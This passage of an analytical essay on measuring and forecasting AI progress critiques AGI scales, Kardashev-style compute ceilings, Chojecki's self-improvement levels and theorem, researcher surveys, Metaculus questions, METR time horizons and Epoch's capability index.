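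Both scales are more informative than OpenAI's five levels because they show where a system is weak. A critic can challenge GPT-5's zero for memory storage by producing a system that passes the memory tasks, but it is hard to know what would refute a claim to have reached "Reasoners". Neither scale requires AI to gain abilities in a fixed order across domains. A low total does not guarantee safety. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some dangerous systems, such as one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, could arrive before AGI.

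### From 57% to 100%

A naive straight-line projection from the two published totals would put AI at 100% in early 2029. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years.

Extending the trend for each ability separately gives a different answer. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points between the two models. If those trends continued, none of the three would reach full marks, so the total wouldn't either. The 2029 date assumes that gains in mathematics or hearing can be used to predict how fast memory will improve.

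Khoja and Hiscott instead assess how hard each remaining gap will be to close. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with 88.9% for people. On MindCube, which tests memory for locations, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, including the one in judging whether events in a video are physically possible, where models were still barely better than chance.

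The exception is memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Breakthroughs can't be forecast by extending a trend line. Khoja still gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half marks for memory storage, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance of that much progress on memory by the end of 2028. In a later note on their article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

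The forecast has dates, probabilities and a threshold, but it doesn't specify who will do the grading. Two careful graders could give the same model 94% and 96%, and then disagree about whether the forecast came true. The two published totals for GPT-5 already differ by a point.

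## Kardashev's scale applied to computing and AI

Test scores measure what an AI system can do, but not how many copies of it a civilisation could run. That number depends partly on the power available, and Kardashev's types rank civilisations by the power they use. Four preprints from 2025 and 2026 connect his scale to computing or AI. Two estimate how much computing a given amount of power could support. A third divides world energy use by the computing done for Bitcoin, and the fourth uses numbered types for AI agents but leaves out power.

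### From watts to brains

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much machine thinking each of Kardashev's types could support:

C = f × P × η

Here P is the civilisation's power in watts, f is the fraction of that power used for machine thinking, and η is the number of operations its computers perform per joule. An operation is a FLOP, one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. C is the resulting number of operations per second.

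Sharma sets η at 10¹² FLOP per joule. Nvidia's B200 chip reaches about four times that at its advertised peak for training AI, but real workloads also use energy for memory, networks and cooling. The supercomputer El Capitan, which does more precise arithmetic, reaches 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule.

If a Type I civilisation spends 1% of its power on machine thinking, the formula gives

C = 0.01 × 10¹⁶ × 10¹² = 10²⁶ FLOP per second

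To make this number easier to picture, Sharma divides it by an estimate of the human brain's processing rate, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The result is 10¹⁰ brain-equivalents, or one per person in a world of ten billion. But published estimates of the brain's rate differ at least a hundredfold, so the result is at least that uncertain.

| Brain's processing rate (FLOP per second) | Brain-equivalents, Type I at 1% | Per person |
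|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁹ | 0.1 |

The estimates differ because researchers don't agree on what counts as an operation in a brain. Counting only the signals that cross synapses gives a low figure. Adding the processing within each neuron, and then the slower chemical signals, gives a much higher one. In a later passage, Sharma extends the range to 10¹⁸, which would leave one brain-equivalent for every hundred people. Moravec's older figure of 10¹⁴, which Bostrom used for his dates, would leave a hundred brain-equivalents per person.

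Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a rough yardstick and does not claim that a given number of FLOPs is enough to produce a mind. That caution is justified, because Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 without becoming generally intelligent.

The same method gives an estimate for the present. Data centres drew an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts in 2024, about 0.24% of the world's energy use. Sharma allows for cooling and other overheads, assumes that 5–30% of the rest goes to machine learning, and gets between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP per second. At the central brain estimate, that is roughly 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Yet Sharma also lists as a robust conclusion that Earth already supplies "tens of millions". Even the lowest brain estimate in the table gives at most about 11 million. A world that spent 1% of its energy on machine thinking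 would have about 20 million, which fits the larger claim.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine thinking today, since the world could devote far more energy to it. This is true relative to present use, but capacity is a serious limit if the aim is one brain-equivalent per person. With η at 10¹² FLOP per joule, the world's entire energy supply would provide only one brain-equivalent for every five people in a population of ten billion. More efficient hardware would cut the share of today's energy needed to give everyone one to 50% at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 5% at 10¹⁴ and 0.5% at 10¹⁵.

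In this formula, chips that are 500 times as efficient are worth as much as 500 times the power. Humanity could therefore have the machine thinking of a Type I civilisation without moving up Kardashev's scale at all. (Sharma also repeats the mistake of reading a K of 0.73 as about three quarters of the way to Type I.)

### What a ceiling can rule out

Sharma describes the exercise as "calibration, not prediction". The formula gives the most computing that a certain power and efficiency allow. It contains no rate of growth, so it can't give a date. It can still show that a forecast is impossible without more power or better efficiency.

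The largest AI training runs of 2026 use an estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, such a run takes 3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 83 gigawatt-hours, roughly four days of Estonia's electricity consumption. Sharma extends this to 2035 at three growth rates. The last column below compares the energy a single run would then need, if efficiency stayed the same, with world energy use in 2025.

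| Yearly growth in training compute | Size of one run in 2035 (FLOP) | Energy needed with 2026 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (trend through 12 models) | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 4% of a year's world energy use |
| 4.2 times (an earlier published estimate) | 1.2 × 10³² | 20% of a year's world energy use |
| 10 times | 3 × 10³⁵ | 500 years of world energy use |

The scenario in the last row can't happen with anything like present hardware. Even if the energy available for training grew a thousandfold, chips would have to become a million times as efficient, a gain that Sharma puts at or near the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing at room temperature. The first two rows would require large but possible gains in efficiency. The calculation doesn't determine whether engineers will achieve those gains or companies will stop making their training runs larger.

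### Counting operations

Critics have long objected that K gives no credit for using power well. In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Gurses responds by adding a term for efficiency:

Ξ = K + B

Ξ is the Greek capital letter xi, K is the usual Kardashev index, and B depends on the energy a civilisation spends on each "control operation", which sets one two-way choice in the physical world to a specified value, whatever its value was before. A logic gate that overwrites its output with a 1 performs one control operation. Adding the right amino acid to a protein counts as about 4.3, because choosing among 20 amino acids takes log₂ 20 bits. Burning fuel or heating a room doesn't count, because neither puts matter into a specified state.

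If each operation costs ε joules, a civilisation with P watts can perform at most P/ε operations per second. Physics sets a minimum for ε in many cases. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a machine sets it to 0 without checking. The bit is now less disordered than before, so by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder has to go somewhere else. Usually it leaves as heat, and the minimum amount is

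kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature at which the civilisation gives off the heat. This is the thermal floor. At room temperature it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Gurses uses the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, 2.725 kelvins, because it is the coldest sky into which any civilisation can now radiate. The floor there is 2.61 × 10⁻²³ joules, and the efficiency index is

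B = log₁₀(2.61 × 10⁻²³ / ε) / 10

An operation at the floor has a B of zero, and each tenfold increase in its cost lowers B by 0.1.

For humanity, Gurses starts with the switching of a logic gate, which takes about 0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of electricity. Producing and delivering a joule of electricity uses about 2.3 joules of primary energy, which brings the cost to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This gives

B = log₁₀(2.61 × 10⁻²³ / 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) / 10 = −0.78

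Ξ = 0.73 − 0.78 = −0.05

A civilisation with one megawatt of power that used the minimum possible energy per operation would score zero. Humanity has 19 million times as much power but could perform only about a third as many operations.

K is a logarithm of power and B is a logarithm of operations per joule, so their sum, Ξ, is a logarithm of operations per second. A one-point increase in Ξ therefore multiplies operations per second by a fixed factor, as a one-point increase in K does for power.

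Humanity's rating depends heavily on which operation one chooses. Each row in the next table assumes that all of humanity's power goes to one kind of operation.

| Operation | Primary energy per operation (joules) | Ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Making one transistor in a chip factory | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | −1.25 |
| Storing one bit on a solid-state drive | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.63 |
| Producing one bit of a result on El Capitan | 5.9 × 10⁻¹³ | −0.31 |
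| Switching a logic gate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −0.05 |
| Specifying one bit of a protein with a ribosome | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 |

Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are in the table because biologists can write the genetic instructions they follow. Gurses says that a capacity refers to one class of operation and that a civilisation's overall capacity is the largest of its capacities. By that rule humanity's overall score would be 0.27, which corresponds to about 1,400 times as many operations as the score of −0.05. Even within computing, the choice between a single gate and a whole supercomputer changes the answer by a factor of 400. The transistor figure is only a lower bound on Ξ, because making one transistor specifies many bits.

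These are capacities, not amounts of work done. Data centres accounted for only about 0.7% of humanity's primary energy in 2025.

The comparison over time is more useful than any single rating because it can use the same kind of operation throughout. Between the early computer ENIAC in 1950 and El Capitan in 2025, the energy per operation fell by a factor of about five trillion, while humanity's power rose only sixfold. Growth in power accounted for just 6% of the gain in Ξ, so K misses most of the progress in computing. Gurses finds that reaching Type I with today's logic gates would add 0.27 to humanity's score, while cutting those gates' energy use to the thermal floor at room temperature would add 0.57.

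The floor of kT ln 2 applies only to computing that erases information, and it does not show how far engineers will get. A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so it can in principle perform logical steps using less energy than that. Gurses leaves such steps out of the count.

Barrow's inward scale contributes less to the index than the paper's title suggests. The formula for B doesn't include length, and Gurses shows that using smaller objects doesn't lower the thermal floor. The minimum energy needed to set a randomly placed atom is the same as for a switch large enough to see. Smaller devices have helped because they waste less energy above that floor. The energy needed to switch a device has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, and Gurses attributes around five of those to miniaturisation.

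Adding efficiency also gives up the main advantage that Ćirković claimed for Kardashev's types, which is that astronomers can in principle infer a civilisation's power from its waste heat. They can't infer from heat alone how many operations the power was used for. Ξ also doesn't measure whether those operations were worth doing. As Gurses notes, a random pattern counts for as much as a working machine with the same number of specified bits.

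### Energy per Bitcoin hash

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich measures efficiency by dividing the world's energy production by the number of hashes the Bitcoin network performs each second, and treats a falling ratio as progress. A hash is a fixed calculation that Bitcoin miners repeat with different inputs until one of them gets a winning result. In 2024 the world produced 2.0 × 10¹³ watts and the network ran at 6.2 × 10²⁰ hashes per second, so the ratio was about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules per hash.

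Gurovich chose Bitcoin because its computing leaves a public record that is hard to forge and covers the whole network. Gurovich knows of no other computation with such a record, but stresses that the hashrate is only a stand-in for computing in general.

It is a poor stand-in because almost all of the change in the ratio comes from the growth of Bitcoin, which depends on its price as well as on better chips. The network's hash rate rose by nearly 14 powers of ten between 2009, when it was about 7 million hashes per second, and 2024, while world energy use grew by only about a third. If the price collapsed and half the miners switched off their machines, the ratio would roughly double, and humanity would appear to have become half as efficient.

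The problem is even clearer with AI. A new AI data centre adds to the world's energy use but performs no hashes, so it worsens the ratio however much useful work it does. The ratio also doesn't measure the efficiency of any real machine, because its energy figure includes fuel for lorries and heating for houses.

### Numbered types for AI agents

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, keeps Kardashev's numbered types but drops energy as the measure. Chojecki complains that popular ladders of AI describe their levels without providing a way to measure them. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale instead scores an agent from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes. The table includes the minimum scores for the levels called "Baby AGI" (AAI-3) and "Full AGI" (AAI-4).

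| Axis | What the score reflects | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families done well enough | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Memory | How slowly it forgets and how well it retrieves facts | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | Success with a range of tools, even after they change | 0.7 | 0.80 |
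| Self-revision | Gains from changes it makes to itself | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Sociality | How much a team of agents outperforms one agent on the same budget | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | Reliable and safe action by robots | Optional | Optional |
| World model | Accuracy of the probabilities it states, by Brier score | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Acceptable tasks per hour for each dollar of hourly cost | 0.6 | 0.80 |

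On most axes, a score of 0 means the system performs no better than a chosen baseline, such as a well-tuned single agent, and a score of 1 means it matches a chosen target, such as a team of experts. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline and target. Chojecki requires testers to publish both and keep them fixed while they compare systems.

A weighted geometric mean combines the ten scores into one index. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give

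(0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.72

The ordinary average would be 0.82. Chojecki's default weights are 1.5 for self-revision, 0.5 for embodiment and 1 for each of the other axes. With these weights, the same agent would score 0.65 if its weak axis were self-revision and 0.81 if it were embodiment.

An agent's level depends on more than its index. To reach a level, the agent has to pass each of that level's "gates", which include the minimum scores above and further tests of whether it can improve and look after itself. An agent therefore can't make up for poor planning with excellent memory, even if its average is high.

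One of these further tests uses the self-improvement coefficient, κ, the gain in the index per unit of resources the agent consumes. If an agent uses ten units of computing time to raise its index from 0.50 to 0.56, κ is 0.006 per unit.

An agent's score might also rise because the tasks get easier or its tools improve, so Chojecki tests for self-revision by comparing the agent with a frozen copy of it. In one example, an agent rebuilds the index it uses to look things up, and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. Chojecki attributes the difference, 0.04, to self-revision.

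There are also two "closure" tests. For maintenance closure, the agent's index must stay at or above 80% of its starting value for seven days while websites and software change, without human repairs. For expansion closure, the agent must find and install a new tool that measurably improves its work, and the gain must disappear when testers remove the tool. These are good tests because an agent could fail them, and the second checks that the tool caused the improvement.

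| Level | Name | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-0 | Fixed automation | Follows scripts and fails when conditions change slightly |
| AAI-1 | Agentic language model | Plans and uses at least three tools with 60% success |
| AAI-2 | Self-improving AI | κ above zero for seven days in one field; maintenance closure |
| AAI-3 | "Baby AGI" | κ above a set threshold in several fields; expansion closure |
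| AAI-4 | Full AGI | Matches professionals in all task families, still improves itself and passes both closure tests |
| AAI-5 | Superintelligence | Clearly outperforms teams of experts, with little or no slowdown in its improvement |

The emphasis on self-improvement leads to some odd ratings. Most people would call a system AGI if it did every desk job as well as a professional but never changed itself, and Google DeepMind's grid would rate it at least Competent. On Chojecki's scale it could not get past AAI-1, because every higher level requires a positive κ.

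The opposite problem appears at the top of the scale, because the index can't exceed 1. An agent that already scores 0.98 has almost no room to improve, so its κ must soon fall below any fixed threshold, and it could lose its AAI-4 rating despite being nearly perfect. Chojecki recognises that scores bunch up near 1 and offers a stretched version of the index that avoids this, but keeps the original definition for the official gates.

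Nobody can apply the scale yet. Chojecki's paper outlines a benchmark that would include a 30-day software project and websites whose layout keeps changing, but it leaves the actual tasks to future work. The paper also gives no value for the κ threshold at AAI-3 and AAI-4, though testers would have to publish one before an audit.

The paper's results table lists invented scores for four imaginary agents, and Chojecki clearly labels them as synthetic. Two of these agents score zero on self-revision. Under the paper's rule, a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, but the table gives them 0.13 and 0.40. The 0.40 equals the ordinary average of that agent's nine listed scores. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the formula works as described or where a real system would rank.

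Chojecki's "delegability frontier" could be useful without the levels. It plots the quality of an agent's work against how much human help it is allowed. An agent may do excellent work when people can step in ten times per task, but the quality may drop when they can step in only twice. A curve like this would show how much help OpenAI's research intern needs.

### The proof that "Baby AGI" becomes superintelligence

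Chojecki also presents a theorem that an agent at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 in a finite time, provided that six assumptions hold:

1. The agent's rate of self-improvement keeps rising fast enough.
2. It always spends resources at or above some minimum rate.
3. Any axis below the next level's minimum improves by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
4. The agent continues to pass the closure tests.
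5. It keeps finding useful tools and making useful revisions.
6. Wherever it doesn't yet beat the experts by the required margin, it gains on them by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.

The third and sixth assumptions contain most of the conclusion. A runner who keeps gaining at least one metre a minute on the leader will catch her, but that arithmetic gives no reason to expect him to keep gaining. Chojecki likewise assumes that progress in AI agents won't stall. People dispute this, because each improvement might require more resources than the last until progress stopped.

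The first assumption has a mathematical problem as well. Chojecki converts κ into a normalised rate, r, that is always below 1, and assumes that for all later spending R

dr/dR ≥ a(1 − r)^β, with a > 0 and 0 < β < 1

If β = ½ and the starting rate is zero, the inequality forces r to reach 1 by the time the agent has spent 2/a units. But r is always below 1 by definition, and under one of the two conversions Chojecki suggests, reaching 1 would require an infinite gain per unit of resources. The assumption therefore can't hold for all later spending, although the theorem requires it to. Requiring it only up to some target below 1 could fix this, but the conclusion would still depend mostly on the third and sixth assumptions.

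The fifth assumption has a smaller gap. It guarantees only that innovation continues at a positive rate, which can be too low to meet the innovation score of at least 0.8 that AAI-5 requires.

The theorem is still useful as a list of what someone would have to show before claiming that self-improvement leads to superintelligence. It gives no date, because nobody has measured the constants in its assumptions, and no system has yet been certified at AAI-3, where the argument begins.

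### Higher types as goals

A company or political movement can also adopt a higher type as a goal, which is different from an upper limit or a forecast. Physics may permit a Dyson swarm, and a company may sincerely want to build one, but that alone is no reason to expect one by a particular date.

Terafab, a chip project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, would move humanity only slightly up Kardashev's scale. According to Sharma, Musk announced it in March 2026 with an initial investment of $55 billion and the aim of producing more than a terawatt (10¹² watts) of AI computing capacity a year. One year's output would draw about 18 times as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2025, but adding a terawatt to humanity's present power use would raise K by only about 0.002. At a steady terawatt a year, reaching Type I would take about 10,000 years, and matching the Sun's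 output (Type II) would take about 380 trillion years. Reaching Type II would therefore require exponential growth that continues long after Terafab, and the announcement is not evidence of that.

Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, aims for 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2029, a millionth of the power of a Type I civilisation. As a forecast, this is far better than "We will reach Type II" because it has an amount and a deadline. But it still needs resolution criteria. Sharma mentions reports from 2025 that Stargate had partly shifted from building data centres to leasing them, so people could disagree about whether leased capacity counts.

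A higher type also isn't necessarily better for the people in it. Sharma emphasises that one brain-equivalent per person is only an average. A Type I civilisation in which one company controlled all ten billion brain-equivalents would score the same as one in which everybody had their own.

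## Surveys, prediction platforms and trend forecasts of AI

None of the scales for civilisations or AI includes a rate of progress, so none can predict dates. Date forecasts come instead from surveys of researchers, predictions that volunteers post on public websites, analysts' extensions of measured trends, and scenarios in which small teams give each event a month. In 2026, these four methods gave dates for roughly human-level AI ranging from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answered and exactly what they were asked.

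### Asking AI researchers

Katja Grace has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to the *FAQ* on methods from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI. The survey's main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

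Some respondents give the years by which they think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and others give its probability by three stated years. The organisers fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

That year is now 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey. The results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the release of GPT-5. The table also gives dates for a second question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation.

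| Survey | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (2059 in Portfolio's report) | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasters who use their information well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier surveys were too cautious. This inference is a little weaker because the respondents weren't all the same people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies the same idea to individual forecasters. If their past changes suggest which way they will revise their forecasts next, they have a reason to make that revision now.

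For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. The organisers checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The leading AI companies also publish less than they used to, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, which may bias the results in the other direction.

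The survey's HLMI forecasts can't be checked for a long time, but some of its nearer-term ones can. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to build a payment website from scratch and write a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician.

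An older survey gave similar dates. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey from 2012–13 reposted in 2025, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. The survey's definition was easier to meet, since a machine had only to do most professions as well as a typical person, so the researchers of 2024 expected a more demanding kind of AI at about the same time.

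### How the wording moves the date

In the 2024 survey, full automation is forecast to come 56 years after HLMI. It shouldn't come later at all, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent had to notice the contradiction. Before answering the occupation question, respondents also considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a difficult job may well give a later date than someone who has only read "every task". Portfolio reports that the organisers aren't sure why the gap is so large.

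The same survey supports both 2042 and 2098 as "what AI researchers think", and I would not trust either date to within a decade.

Smaller polls vary even more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, covers a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. So about two thirds thought AGI already existed or would by 2031, although more than half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the definition requires much less than the ability to do all intellectual tasks.

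### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that answers new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

Its definition of AGI has two parts. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote to the report describes the threshold differently, as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work.)

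The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Because of the "if", a person who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That chance would reach 50% only in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

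This date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though AI Impacts uses a stricter definition, which requires machines to do physical tasks as well and to do them more cheaply than people. The definitions alone would make AI Impacts' date the later one, so the difference must come from the respondents, how the organisers asked the question, or the condition that a majority of the panel has to agree.

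Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for an agreed test, but it can confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported a question of this kind, which asked what share of the panel would later choose a certain scenario as the best match to reality. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress", so a forecast of 23% on this question is not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after a commenter pointed out the mistake.

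The panel also places AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts' average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The rise suggests that experts came to expect a larger effect from AI, but we can't tell how much larger because the scale only puts inventions in order.

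The panel's short-range questions are its most useful, because the forecasts can soon be proved wrong. One was about the longest software task, in human working time, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey began, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by December, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. A new measurement on 8 May, before the survey closed, was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

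*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven. A blog post is weak evidence for such an important result. If the proof holds up, the median expert was right to think success by 2040 more likely than not, but it came 14 years before that deadline.

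### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a community median that gives more weight to recent ones. Unlike most surveys, it sets detailed resolution criteria in advance. Its two main questions on AGI each require one unified system to pass four tests.

| "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
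|---|---|
| Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which skilled judges can also send images and sound |
| Score at least 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large multiple-choice test, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Match the top quarter of students on a school mathematics exam after seeing very few examples | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
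| Explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' own list of questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general system (about 1,900 forecasters).

Both dates have moved much earlier. In early 2022, the median forecast for the general system was in the 2050s. It fell to about 2040 by that November, after a run of impressive new models, and to about 2031 by the end of 2024. It has since moved slightly later. The median for the weakly general system fell from the 2040s to the late 2020s over the same period in 2022. Most forecasters were watching the same news, so having thousands of forecasts gave little protection against a shared mistake.

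Precise criteria also become outdated. By 2026, leading models found the school exam and the pronoun questions easy. AI companies have little reason to spend time on the remaining two tests, an old style of Turing test and a 1984 video game, so the 2028 date may partly reflect when somebody will bother to run them.

The answer to Metaculus's general AI question depends heavily on when a system can assemble a model car. A system that did every office job very well but lacked the dexterity to build the car would fail Metaculus's test but meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The dates "2032" and "2050" are therefore not directly comparable, because they refer to systems with different abilities.

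### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, supplies the measurement behind many trend forecasts. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then give the same tasks to a model. The longer a task takes people, the less often the model tends to succeed. A curve of the following kind describes this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

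Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. Horizons are measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
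| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are mostly around four months.

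When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need long tasks that the model often fails, and METR had too few. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed after that, but METR can't tell which from these tasks.

Suppose that the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 more doublings. At 89 days each, that happens in January 2027. At four months each it happens in about May 2027, and at 196 days in January 2028. Over such a short distance, the choice of rate moves the date by only a year. (For Type I civilisations, a similar choice moved it by centuries.)

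Using horizons to forecast when AI can replace programmers is harder, because one has to decide what horizon that takes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later called it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also described strong disagreement about whether the doublings should keep getting faster, which can change the forecast enormously.

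### An index that doesn't run out as easily

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. It treats a model's score on each one as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests. When the best models all pass a benchmark, harder ones take over.

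GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year.

The index's zero is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius, so a model scoring 167 is not 11% more capable than one scoring 150. Under the index's formula, a five-point gain multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. This doesn't show that five points are equally useful to a chemist or an employer at both ends of the scale, and no score on the index marks AGI.

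In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's trend. The two estimates are not independent, though, because analysts derived the rule from models that METR had measured.

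Naam mainly argues that neither measure describes real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks inside their own companies. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on ECI and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

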